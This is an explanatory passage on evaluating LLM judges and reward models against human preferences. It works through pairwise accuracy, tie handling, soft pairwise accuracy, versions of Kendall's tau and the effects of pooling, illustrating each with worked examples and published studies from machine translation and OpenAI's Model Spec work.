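A pairwise judge's preferences can be circular, just as a human rater's can. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and prefers all three to D. No ranking can match all these choices. A, B and C have two wins each, and Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores, so the tester knows only that D is last.

The statisticians Kendall and Smith devised a check that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) discusses in connection with LLM judges: count the sets of three responses whose preferences form a circle. If there are n responses and response i wins w_i of its comparisons, the number of circles is

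d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1) / 12 − ½ × (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²).

In this case, d = 7 − ½ × (4 + 4 + 4 + 0) = 1. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three responses. Four responses contain four such sets, so this judge would also average one circle per prompt. A tester therefore needs the rate of circles over many prompts to tell a fairly consistent judge from a random one.

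In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had LLM judges compare three models' responses to AlpacaEval prompts and measured how often the judges' preferences were circular. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were similarly capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were circular on 21% to 23%, not far from the rate for random choices.

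Order bias caused some of the circles, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced them on prompts where every verdict stayed the same when the responses were swapped. Averaging over both orders gave GPT-4 Turbo 17% to 44% fewer circles than showing each pair in a random order. It didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose averaged preferences were often close to 50:50. Letting the judge declare ties made both order bias and circles worse.

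If a judge's preferences are circular, a ranking made by comparing every model with one fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval does, depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each of them as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They then ran a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%.

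Twenty models make 190 pairs. If there were no ties, the fixed baseline put 173 of them in the same order as Chatbot Arena and the round-robin put 177, a gain of only four pairs. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long responses. Without it, the correlations were 63.2% and 68.4%, or 155 and 160 pairs, so correcting for length improved the match far more than the round-robin did. These results are for rankings of models over many prompts and don't show how well the judge ranks four responses to one prompt. But a full round-robin of four responses takes only six comparisons, so there is little reason to use a fixed baseline.

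Having the judge write about each response before comparing them may also help. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tried this with five small or older judges in *EigenBench*. The share of circular sets fell from 5–15% to 3–6%. Order bias mostly fell too, though GPT-4.1 Nano still chose the first response in both orders on 24% of pairs, down from 42%.

### A judge that applies a written standard

A tester can give the judge a document and ask which response follows it more closely, instead of asking which is better in general. The ranking then depends on both the document and how the judge interprets it.

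In *EigenBench*, the document is a "constitution", a list of criteria for a value such as kindness. The judge comments on each response in light of the criteria, then chooses between the two on each criterion. Chang and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and recorded contradictory choices as ties. They also asked people to compare responses on the same eight criteria for kindness. The scores derived from a language model's choices differed from a person's about as much as two people's differed from each other. Because the people used the same criteria, this is evidence that the judges applied the text roughly as people would, but not that people would endorse the criteria.

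OpenAI's *Collective alignment* study, published in August 2025, was closer to a test of endorsement. OpenAI had roughly 1,000 participants react to examples rather than read the whole Model Spec. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer and prepared four responses to each, three generated to cover a range of realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts by personal preference and explained the rankings. Participants also scored rubrics that OpenAI had written for judging the responses and wrote some of their own.

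For the main result, OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as its Model Spec Ranker, the model that ranked the same responses by the Spec. If the average agreement of about 80% is a share of pairs, that is slightly fewer than five of the six pairs per prompt.

To see where people and the ranker differed, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec, and computed agreement for the most relevant ones. Agreement was high on the principles of honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The gaps clustered at what OpenAI calls speech boundaries, such as political and sexual content. Since the prompts were deliberately contentious, agreement on everyday requests could well be different. (*CoVal*, the later study by Hitzig and colleagues, draws on the same participants.)

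OpenAI also used the ranker to look for improvements to the Spec. A reasoning model proposed new wording based on the disagreements, and OpenAI tested whether the change would bring the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. Researchers also drafted changes by hand after reading participants' explanations. In one conversation, they inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others.

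The 80% is hard to interpret mainly because the ranker has its own bias. OpenAI says that reasoning models don't follow rules perfectly and that the Spec leaves a lot open. It gives the example of the instruction that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to several rankings. It also says that the ranker had already trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec.

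This could inflate the result. If GPT-5 Thinking had already learned what people tend to like, it might have agreed with the participants often even without the Spec. A tester could check by having the same model rank the responses with no Spec in the prompt. If agreement stayed near 80%, the study would be evidence about GPT-5 Thinking's training but little evidence that the public agrees with the Spec.

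## Computing pairwise accuracy

Once a tester has people's preferences and a model's ranking of the same responses, pairwise accuracy takes a single division:

pairwise accuracy = comparisons on which the model and the people favour the same response / all comparisons.

What counts as one comparison depends on the target. For predicting individual raters, each rater's preference on each pair is one comparison, and model M scores 17 / 30 = 0.57. For recovering the group's order, each pair is one comparison with the reference ranking, A C B D, and M, which is wrong only on B and C, scores 5 / 6 = 0.83. (The first score is lower because no ranking can match raters who disagree with each other, which a later section takes up.)

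Hitzig and colleagues computed pairwise accuracy against both individual and averaged rankings. They scored responses by how well they met criteria that participants had written, then asked 982 people to rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. When two responses had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged the raters' rankings for each prompt, the scores put 75% or 76% of pairs in the same order as the average, depending on the version of the criteria. Reporting only the first figure would probably make the method look much worse than reporting only the second.

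### When the model ties two responses

Suppose an LLM judge gives A a 5, B and C a 4, and D a 2. It orders five of the six pairs, all of them as the reference ranking does, and ties B and C. Its accuracy depends on what the tester does with that tie:

| Rule for the tie | Against the reference ranking | Against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as an error | 5 / 6 = 0.83 | 15 / 30 = 0.50 |
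| Give half credit | 5.5 / 6 = 0.92 | 17.5 / 30 = 0.58 |
| Drop the pair | 5 / 5 = 1.00 | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |

Dropping the pair gives the judge a perfect score against the reference ranking even though it couldn't order B and C. A cruder judge that gave A a 5 and the other three responses a 3 would order half of the pairs and also score 1.00. Judges are most likely to tie responses that are close in quality, so dropping ties removes the hardest pairs, and a judge that ties more often is scored on easier pairs.

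The treatment of ties can change the score substantially. GPT-5 tied 67% of pairs in the study of best-of-N decisions described earlier. A judge that tied that many and ordered 80% of the rest correctly would score 0.80 if ties were dropped and 0.60 if each tie earned half credit.

Machine-translation researchers have met the same problem in testing "metrics", programs that score translations much as reward models score responses. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines a contest whose organisers averaged a correlation over source sentences. The average left out any sentence for which a metric gave every translation the same score, because the correlation was undefined there. MaTESe, which ties often, beat Metric-X, which rarely does, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences alone, Metric-X was ahead by 0.296 to 0.281.

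Counting ties as errors has the opposite fault, because it rewards guessing. A judge that broke its ties by tossing a coin would get about half of them right and raise its score without knowing anything more about the responses. Half credit for a tie equals the expected score from a coin toss, so a judge gains nothing on average by abstaining or by guessing at random. Half credit is therefore a sensible default when people have named a winner. The tester should also report the share of pairs the judge tied, because a judge that ties most pairs may be of little use even if it orders the rest well.

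### When people tie two responses

Raters may also declare two responses equally good, and averaging their rankings can produce a tie where no rater gave one. Many testers drop these pairs, as Hitzig and colleagues did in their comparison with individual raters. This is reasonable if there are few ties or if the model is only used to pick the better response. But correctly predicting a tie then doesn't raise a model's accuracy.

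In translation, ties are too common to ignore. Annotators mark the errors in each translation, and two translations without errors tie. In data from the 2022 contest at WMT, the main annual machine-translation conference, annotators tied 53% of the pairs of German translations of the same English sentence. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that counts a correct tie as a success:

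accuracy with ties = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both tie) / all pairs.

They illustrate it with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric is right on 14 of the 15 pairs and the second on only 9, because it misses all six ties. Dropping the pairs that people tied would put the second metric ahead, with 9 of 9 pairs right against 8 of 9.

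This measure would be unfair to a reward model because its scores almost never match exactly. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration, which treats two responses as tied when their scores are within a threshold, ε. They try every difference between two scores in the data as ε and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose people rank A first, tie B and C, and put D last, and a reward model scores them 2.1, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. Without calibration, the reward model is right on five of the six pairs. An ε of 0.2 turns B and C into a tie and makes all six correct. But if B's score were 1.4, the gap between B and C would be larger than the gap between A and B. Any ε large enough to tie B and C would then wrongly tie A and B too, so the best possible accuracy would still be five out of six.

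One objection to tie calibration is that the tester tunes ε on the same data used to compute the score. Deutsch and colleagues accept this because every metric gets the same advantage. They also tested whether an ε chosen on the 2021 data worked on the 2022 data, and vice versa. For one metric, English–German accuracy changed by about 2% in relative terms, but the Chinese–English thresholds transferred poorly, probably because ties had risen from 23% of pairs to 41%. Tuning can fit chance patterns in a small sample, so a tester with only a few hundred pairs would do better to choose ε on separate prompts.

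A second drawback is that calibrated verdicts may not form a ranking. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and ε is 1, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third don't tie.

Deutsch later co-wrote a critique, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025), arguing that the measure treats a trivial difference in quality like a serious one. The main evidence is a "sentinel", a metric that is given the translation but not the source text. It can detect clumsy wording but can't check the meaning, so it should do badly, yet it came sixth of 26 metrics under tie-calibrated accuracy. Dilanni and Deutsch propose instead correlating the sizes of people's score differences with the sizes of the metric's, which put the sentinel 16th. However, a single extreme score can distort this correlation much more than it can distort pairwise accuracy. The correlation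 also requires human scores with meaningful sizes, which raters who only rank responses don't provide.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives full credit or none, even when the evidence behind a preference is weak. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) proposed a version with partial credit in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Their version compares whole translation systems that have translated the same sentences.

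Take two systems, i and j, and the gap between their average human scores. To find out how easily chance could produce the gap, a program swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen sentences, recomputes the gap, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which i's lead over j is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 means that j is, and a value near 0.5 means that the data can't separate them. The program does the same with the metric's scores. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average, over all pairs of systems, of

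1 − |p_human − p_metric|.

Three cases show how the two versions differ:

| p from human scores | p from the metric | Ordinary accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the second case, the metric scores the right system higher but gives only weak evidence of a difference that is clear to people, so it loses credit. In the third, the metric and the people rank the systems in opposite orders, but the evidence is weak for both rankings, so the penalty is small.

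The soft version also distinguishes better between metrics. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so ordinary accuracy can take only 92 values. In one dataset of that size, 21 metrics shared 11 values, while soft accuracy gave each metric its own. Over six datasets, Thompson and colleagues found that soft accuracy increased the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31%. The WMT organisers repeated the comparison in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). They found that the two versions gave similar scores and rankings, but that the soft one separated the metrics into 20 groups, compared with 10 for the ordinary one.

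WMT adopted soft accuracy for comparing systems in 2024 and kept it in 2025, alongside tie-calibrated accuracy for individual translations. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces the change from Pearson's correlation, which a few unusually good or bad systems can distort, to ordinary pairwise accuracy, which proved too coarse, and then to soft accuracy. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of a conference on spoken-language translation, also uses soft accuracy for systems, but it uses tau-b, a form of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties, for individual translations.

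A tester could adapt soft accuracy to single responses by replacing the p-values with the share of raters who prefer A to B and the model's predicted probability that a rater will. The resulting score needs a suitable baseline. In the example, 60% of raters prefer the winning response in every pair, so a model that predicted 50% for every pair would score 0.90, while one that always gave the majority's choice a 95% probability would score only 0.65. The first model describes these raters better, but it is useless for choosing a response.

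### Weighting prompts and raters

The tester should compare only responses to the same prompt, because a model can learn which prompts tend to get good answers without being able to judge the answers. Dilanni and Deutsch tested a sentinel metric whose only input was the source text, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. It still ranked 13th of 26 metrics on a correlation that compared scores across sentences.

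Even when all comparisons are within prompts, prompts with more responses can dominate the result. A prompt with 4 responses has 6 pairs, and one with 10 has 45. Suppose a model is right on 5 of the 6 pairs for the first prompt (83%) and 27 of the 45 for the second (60%). Combining all the pairs gives 32 / 51 = 63%, but averaging the two accuracies gives 72%. Averaging over prompts is usually better, because the number of responses per prompt reflects how the tester built the dataset and rarely relates to how much the prompt matters.

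In OpenAI's study of its Model Spec, each participant ranked responses to between 5 and 20 prompts, so an accuracy computed over all the judgements together would give someone who ranked 20 prompts four times the weight of someone who ranked 5. A tester who wants to know how well a model predicts a typical person's judgements should compute the accuracy for each rater separately and then average the results.

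### Reporting accuracy by the size of the human margin

An error on a pair that split the raters 3 to 2 matters less than an error on a pair where all five agreed, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish them. In the example, all six pairs split 3 to 2, so model M's error on B and C could have been a correct answer if one rater had chosen differently.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, recommend reporting separate figures for each level of human agreement. In one of their datasets, five people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet gave the majority's label on 89% of the items where all five agreed, 78% where four agreed, 61% where fewer agreed, and 82% overall. Elangovan and colleagues report a similar pattern for preferences between chatbot responses.

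They also argue that uncertain items can make a model look as reliable as a person. Corrected for chance, Claude's agreement with the majority was 0.72 over all items, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the unanimous items, Claude's agreement was 0.83 and the people's was 1.00. The second comparison is a little unfair, because those items were selected for the people's agreement, and a sixth person would probably have scored below 1.00 too. The 11% of unanimous items that Claude got wrong are better evidence of a weakness, and a tester should read such cases.

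With only a few raters, the margin is unreliable. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, three raters chosen at random will be unanimous 28% of the time.

Some studies group pairs by the gap between the model's scores. Hitzig and colleagues found that the higher-scoring response was more likely to win when its lead was larger. This is evidence that the size of the lead is informative, but it doesn't show whether the model fails on pairs that people find easy.

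### Baselines other than 0.5

A model that guesses at random will average 0.5 on pairs without ties, but a crude rule can do better. If raters choose the longer response in 62% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer one scores 0.62. A model with an accuracy of 0.65 beats that rule by only three percentage points.

Splitting the pairs by length can show whether the model has learned much more than the rule. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the model is right on 650:

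| Pairs | Number | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the longer response | 620 | 540 (87%) |
| Raters prefer the shorter response | 380 | 110 (29%) |

This model mostly follows length. A second model could reach 0.65 by being right about 65% of the time in both rows, and it would be much more useful.

Other simple rules worth trying are always picking the first response, or picking the response from whichever language model has the best overall record. A reward model given the responses without the prompt is the counterpart of the translation sentinels. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, the test probably rewards style more than relevance.

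Giving credit for correctly predicted ties also changes the baseline. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, a metric that tied every pair scored 0.534, and the best real metric scored 0.605. Comparing the best metric with a baseline of 0.5 would therefore overstate how well it did.

Baselines can also raise doubts about the measure. At WMT 2025, GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking translation systems, with a soft accuracy of 0.849. On individual translations, its tie-calibrated accuracy was 0.489, slightly below the 0.494 of a sentinel baseline that had no access to the source text. GPT-4.1 may be poor at comparing individual translations, but the critique by Dilanni and Deutsch suggests that the measure may also score the sentinel too highly. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the metrics' rankings on individual translations and called for more analysis.

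### Confidence intervals

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a percentage assumes independent observations, but pairs from the same prompt are not independent. If a reward model badly overrates response D, it will probably get D's comparisons with A, B and C all wrong. Pairs from the same rater aren't independent either, because a few strong tastes can decide many of a person's choices.

The example is an extreme case. If we treat model M's 30 comparisons with individual raters as independent, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 30) = 0.09. But M's accuracy for the five raters is 1, 1, 0.83, 0 and 0. These have a standard deviation of 0.52, so the standard error of their average is 0.52 / √5 = 0.23. Five raters who disagree this much are far too few to estimate how well M would predict a new rater's preferences.

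To allow for dependence within prompts, the tester computes one accuracy per prompt and treats each prompt as a single observation. Suppose a model ranks four responses to each of 100 prompts, and the tester compares its rankings with the reference rankings:

| Pairs correct, out of 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 25 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

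The model is right on 400 of 600 pairs, an accuracy of 0.667. The standard deviation of the 100 prompts' accuracies is 0.290, so the standard error is 0.290 / √100 = 0.029. The 95% confidence interval is

0.667 ± 1.96 × 0.029, or 0.61 to 0.72.

Treating all 600 pairs as independent would have given 0.63 to 0.70, which is too narrow by about a third.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives a similar interval without a formula. The tester draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy. After 1,000 rounds, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the accuracies. The method keeps all pairs from a prompt together, which preserves their dependence. Hitzig and colleagues resampled conversations in this way to get intervals for the scores of OpenAI's models. For accuracy on individual raters' choices, they used standard errors clustered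 by rater.

Resampling prompts shows how much the result might change with new prompts, and resampling raters does the same for new raters. A tester who wants to generalise to both should resample both. To compare two models, the tester should draw the same prompts for both and compute the difference in accuracy in each resample. Hard prompts tend to lower both models' scores, so the difference usually varies less than either score.

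### Picking the best of four

Some benchmarks test only whether the model can find the best response. RewardBench 2, the reward model benchmark introduced earlier, mostly gives the model one chosen response and three rejected ones, and the model succeeds only if it scores the chosen response highest. Chance accuracy on these items is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a pair.

Pairwise accuracy and picking the best response can rank models differently. If the reference ranking is A C B D, a model that ranks the responses C A B D gets five of six pairs right but fails to pick A. A model that ranks them A D B C picks A but gets only three pairs right. Picking the best is the more relevant test if the reward model will choose one of several finished responses, since the order of the others then has no effect. Pairwise accuracy uses more of the information in the raters' rankings.

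A score of 0.70 is therefore more impressive in the best-of-four format. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by the distance from chance to a perfect score puts both formats on a common scale. For pairs, this gives (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40, and for best of four it gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. The adjustment corrects only for guessing, so the scores still won't be comparable if one benchmark's rejected responses are much worse than the other's.

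## Computing Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau starts from the same comparisons as pairwise accuracy, but it subtracts the discordant pairs from the concordant ones. The original version, tau-a, divides the difference by the total number of pairs:

tau-a = (C − D) / P,

where C is the number of concordant pairs, D is the number of discordant pairs, and P = n(n − 1) / 2 is the number of pairs that n responses make. Here are the six pairs for model M (A B C D) and the reference ranking (A C B D):

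| Pair | Preferred in the reference | Preferred by M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | concordant |
| A and C | A | A | concordant |
| A and D | A | A | concordant |
| B and C | C | B | discordant |
| B and D | B | B | concordant |
| C and D | C | C | concordant |

M's tau-a is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Model N ranks the responses in the reverse of M's order, so it has one concordant pair and five discordant pairs, and its tau-a is −0.67.

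If neither ranking has ties, D is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that would turn one ranking into the other. Here, swapping B and C is enough to turn M's ranking into the reference. With four responses, each swap changes tau-a by 2 / 6 = 0.33. Tau-a from a single prompt is therefore very coarse, with only seven possible values between −1 and 1.

### The link to pairwise accuracy

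Suppose that the model ties T pairs and that the tester gives half credit for each. Pairwise accuracy is then (C + T/2) / P. Every pair is concordant, discordant or tied, so P = C + D + T, and

2 × accuracy − 1 = (2C + T − P) / P = (C − D) / P = tau-a.

Tau equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so M's accuracy of 0.83 becomes a tau of 0.67 (calculated before rounding). An accuracy of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 0, and a gain of 0.10 in tau is a gain of five percentage points in accuracy. On one prompt, the two measures carry the same information on different scales, so reporting both adds no evidence for a result.

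The formula helps compare published figures. If the 80% in OpenAI's study of its Model Spec is a share of pairs, it corresponds to a tau of 0.60. The mean tau of 0.54 between two people in the study of mental-health responses corresponds to agreement on 77% of pairs, if ties were rare.

The link also holds for averages, provided that both measures weight the prompts and raters equally. M's tau with the five raters is 1, 1, 0.67, −1 and −1. The average is 0.13, which matches M's accuracy of 0.57 on their individual judgements. The model in the previous section that was right on 400 of 600 pairs over 100 prompts has a mean tau of 0.33. Because tau's scale is twice as wide as accuracy's, the standard error doubles from 0.029 to 0.058, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.45.

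In practice the weights often differ, because many testers compute accuracy over all pairs at once but compute tau for each prompt and then average. Take the earlier example of a model that gets 5 of 6 pairs right on one prompt and 27 of 45 on another. Its taus are 0.67 and 0.20, which average 0.43. Its accuracy over all 51 pairs is 63%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.25. The two figures differ only because the prompt with 45 pairs counts for more in the accuracy.

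### Spearman's correlation on the same data

Spearman's correlation, or rho, is the other common measure of agreement between rankings. It uses the distance between a response's places in the two rankings. If d is that distance and there are no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

A and D have the same place in M's ranking and the reference, and B and C are each one place off. The squared distances sum to 2, so rho is 1 − 12 / 60 = 0.80. Tau was 0.67 for the same two rankings. Rho is usually further from zero than tau, so a rho of 0.80 in one paper is not evidence of better agreement than a tau of 0.67 in another.

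Tau and rho can also rank models differently. If the reference ranking is A C B D, the rankings C A D B and A B D C both have two discordant pairs and a tau of 0.33. The first moves every response one place, which gives a rho of 0.60. The second moves C two places, and because rho squares that distance, it drops to 0.40. Rho is the better choice if one badly misplaced response is worse than several small errors. Tau is easier to explain because it converts directly into a share of pairs.

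Deutsch and colleagues use invented scores for a noisy metric to show how much one extreme value can distort Pearson's correlation. After they added a single point at (100, 100), Pearson's correlation was 0.99 and tau was 0.82. They recommend reporting both statistics when the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

### Tau-b and gamma

When the model ties some pairs, C and D no longer add up to P, and several versions of tau give different answers. Tau-b, which Kendall published in 1945, changes the denominator:

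tau-b = (C − D) / √(P_model × P_human),

where P_model is the number of pairs that the model puts in some order and P_human is the number that people do. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, named after two statisticians, leaves out every tied pair:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

Consider again the judge that gives A a 5, B and C a 4, and D a 2. It has five concordant pairs, no discordant ones and one tie. Tau-a is 5 / 6 = 0.83, tau-b is 5 / √(5 × 6) = 0.91, and gamma is 5 / 5 = 1.00. The cruder judge from the previous section, which gives A a 5 and everything else a 3, has three concordant pairs and three ties. The table adds a fourth version, which counts the model's ties as discordant pairs:

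| Version | Judge that ties B and C | Judge that ties B, C and D | Equivalent rule for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count as discordant | 0.67 | 0.00 | Count a tie as an error |
| Tau-a | 0.83 | 0.50 | Give half credit |
| Tau-b | 0.91 | 0.71 | None |
| Gamma | 1.00 | 1.00 | Drop the pair |

Gamma has the same fault as dropping ties from accuracy, since it gives both judges a perfect score. Tau-b has a milder form of this fault. If the first judge tossed a coin to order B and C, its tau-b would be 1.00 half the time and 0.67 the other half, or 0.83 on average. It gets 0.91 by declaring a tie. Its tau-a averages 0.83 either way. Tau-a is therefore fairer for comparing models that tie at different rates, as long as the reference ranking has no ties.

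Tau-b has an advantage over tau-a when people tie some responses. Suppose the reference ranking also ties B and C. A judge that reproduces it exactly has a tau-b of 5 / √(5 × 5) = 1.00, but a tau-a of only 0.83, because tau-a still counts the tied pair in the denominator. A reward model almost never produces ties, and without one its tau-b here is only 0.91 even if it orders the other five pairs correctly.

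Tau-b still gives fairly little credit for correct ties. In the six-translation example from the previous section, the metric that makes one mistake has a tau-b of 0.78, and the one that misses all six ties has 0.77.

### When tau-b is undefined

If a judge gives all four responses the same score, P_model is 0. Tau-b is then 0 / 0, which is undefined. The same happens if people tie every response. Software typically returns "not a number", and the prompt drops out of the average, as sentences did in the translation contest described earlier.

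A model can raise its average tau-b by producing more ties. Deutsch and colleagues took Metric-X, which rarely gives tied scores, divided its scores into a few bands of equal width, and treated all scores in a band as equal. Its average tau-b rose by a large margin, although the change had only made the metric less precise. Translations of similar quality now tied, and the average no longer included sentences whose translations all fell into one band, which tended to be the hard sentences.

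A tester can count an undefined value as 0, as Dilanni and Deutsch do for their own correlation measure when a metric gives constant scores. Deutsch and colleagues object that this penalises a metric for tying translations that people also tied. The tester can avoid most of this problem by dropping a prompt for all models if people tied every response to it, since there is no order to recover. If only the model tied every response, 0 is a reasonable score because the model failed to recover an order that exists. Either way, the tester should report how many prompts each average covers.

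### Naming the version

WMT, the machine-translation conference, has changed its version of tau several times, so values from different years aren't necessarily comparable. According to Deutsch and colleagues, it counted a metric's ties as discordant in 2010–2012 and 2017–2020, used gamma's formula in 2013, counted the metric's ties only in the denominator in 2014–2016, and used tau-b in 2021 and 2022.

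The treatment of ties can reverse a result. On the English–German data from 2022, GEMBA-GPT-4, a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score, came first of 18 with a tau-b of 0.322, and MaTESe came second with 0.281. When Deutsch and colleagues counted ties as discordant, the two fell to 15th and 16th, with scores of −0.367 and −0.459. Under that version, a metric that ties every pair scores −1, the same as one that reverses every pair. GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe scored below zero because they tied many pairs, not because they ranked translations backwards. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score to about 0.15.

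When a paper reports only "Kendall's tau", it has often used whichever version its software computes. The Python library SciPy computes tau-b by default and also offers tau-c, which adjusts for the number of distinct values in each ranking. It has no option for tau-a because all three versions are equal when there are no ties. A tester who wants tau-a on tied data has to calculate it from the pair counts. Papers should name the version of tau they report and give the share of pairs that the model and the raters tied.

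### Why pooling misleads

So far every comparison has been between responses to the same prompt. It may be tempting to put the responses to all prompts into one long list and compute a single tau, but this can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that people and a model score two responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Response | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 8 | 0.7 |
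| 1 | second | 7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | first | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | second | 3 | 0.4 |

Within each prompt, the model prefers the response that people like less, so tau is −1 for both prompts. Pooling the four responses creates four more pairs, each with one response from each prompt. All four are concordant, because the model and the people both give higher scores to the responses to prompt 1. The pooled tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = +0.33. A tester who saw only this figure would think the model had some ability to choose between responses to the same prompt, but it gets both of those choices wrong.

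The problem becomes worse with more prompts. A test with 100 prompts and four responses to each has 400 responses, or 79,800 pairs. Only 600 of these pairs (0.75%) compare responses to the same prompt. A model that ordered all 600 wrong and all the others right would have a pooled tau of 0.98.

Pooling can also give a good model a low tau. Suppose the model's scores were 0.4 and 0.3 for prompt 1 and 0.8 and 0.7 for prompt 2. Its tau would be +1 within each prompt, but the pooled tau would be −0.33. This could easily happen with a reward model, whose scores are comparable only within a prompt.

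Real metrics show the same effect. In a test by Dilanni and Deutsch, the sentinel metric given only the source text had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.262 with human scores, higher than the 0.229 for CometKiwi, a real metric. When they computed the correlation within each sentence and averaged the results, the sentinel scored 0.000 and CometKiwi scored 0.244. In another test, they added one random amount per sentence to all of that sentence's human scores, which left the order within each sentence unchanged. Of the four measures they compared, only the pooled correlation fell.

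Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three ways to group the scores: pooling everything, grouping by source sentence, and grouping by translation system. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sorts measures into the same three groups. For language models, grouping by system would mean checking whether the judge and the people agree on which of one model's responses to many prompts are best. That can help find the prompts a language model handles badly, but it still compares responses to different prompts. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites a finding from work with sentinel metrics that pooling and grouping by system can both be unfair.

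To test whether a model prefers the same responses as people, a tester should compute tau within each prompt and average the results. Whether tau is computed within prompts or across them also affects how well it predicts the model's usefulness in choosing among responses, as discussed in a later section.

### What guessing would produce

A model that orders four responses at random is equally likely to produce any of the 24 possible orders. Their taus against a reference ranking without ties are:

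| Tau | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The average tau of a random order is 0, but 4 of the 24 possible orders (17%) have a tau of 0.67 or more. Model M's tau of 0.67 on one prompt is therefore very weak evidence that it does better than guessing. Guessing would also produce a perfect match 1 time in 24.

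For n responses without ties, the standard deviation of tau under random guessing is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

If a model guesses, tau has a standard deviation of 0.49 for four responses, 0.25 for ten and 0.07 for 100. Averaging tau over prompts divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts. With four responses to each of 100 prompts, the mean tau from guessing would have a standard deviation of 0.049 and fall between about −0.10 and 0.10 in 95% of tests. A mean tau of 0.33 on 100 prompts is almost seven standard deviations above zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

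Ties change the distribution of tau. SciPy's tutorial *Kendall's tau test* explains that the library can calculate an exact p-value for a moderately sized sample without ties, but uses an approximation when there are ties. The approximation is designed for large samples, and four responses are a very small sample. As an alternative, the tutorial offers a permutation test, which computes tau for every way of pairing the two sets of values.

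For the judge that ties B and C, the tester would assign the scores 5, 4, 4 and 2 to the four responses in every possible way. There are 12 different assignments, and only the judge's own has a tau-b as high as 0.91, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 1/12, or about 8%.

With many prompts there are too many combinations to list, so the tester samples them:

1. Compute the model's tau within each prompt and take the average.
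2. Within each prompt, shuffle the model's scores among the responses and leave the reference ranking alone.
3. Recompute the average tau.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the calculation, say 10,000 times, and find the share of shuffles with an average at least as high as the real one.

That share is the p-value. The scores must stay within their prompt, or the test will have the same problem as a pooled tau.

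A low p-value means only that the model probably does better than guessing. SciPy's documentation warns that it isn't evidence of a large effect. With 10,000 prompts of four responses each, a mean tau of 0.02 would be four standard deviations above zero, but the model would be right on only 51% of pairs. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large the agreement is likely to be.

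### Reward models and a crowd's favourite things

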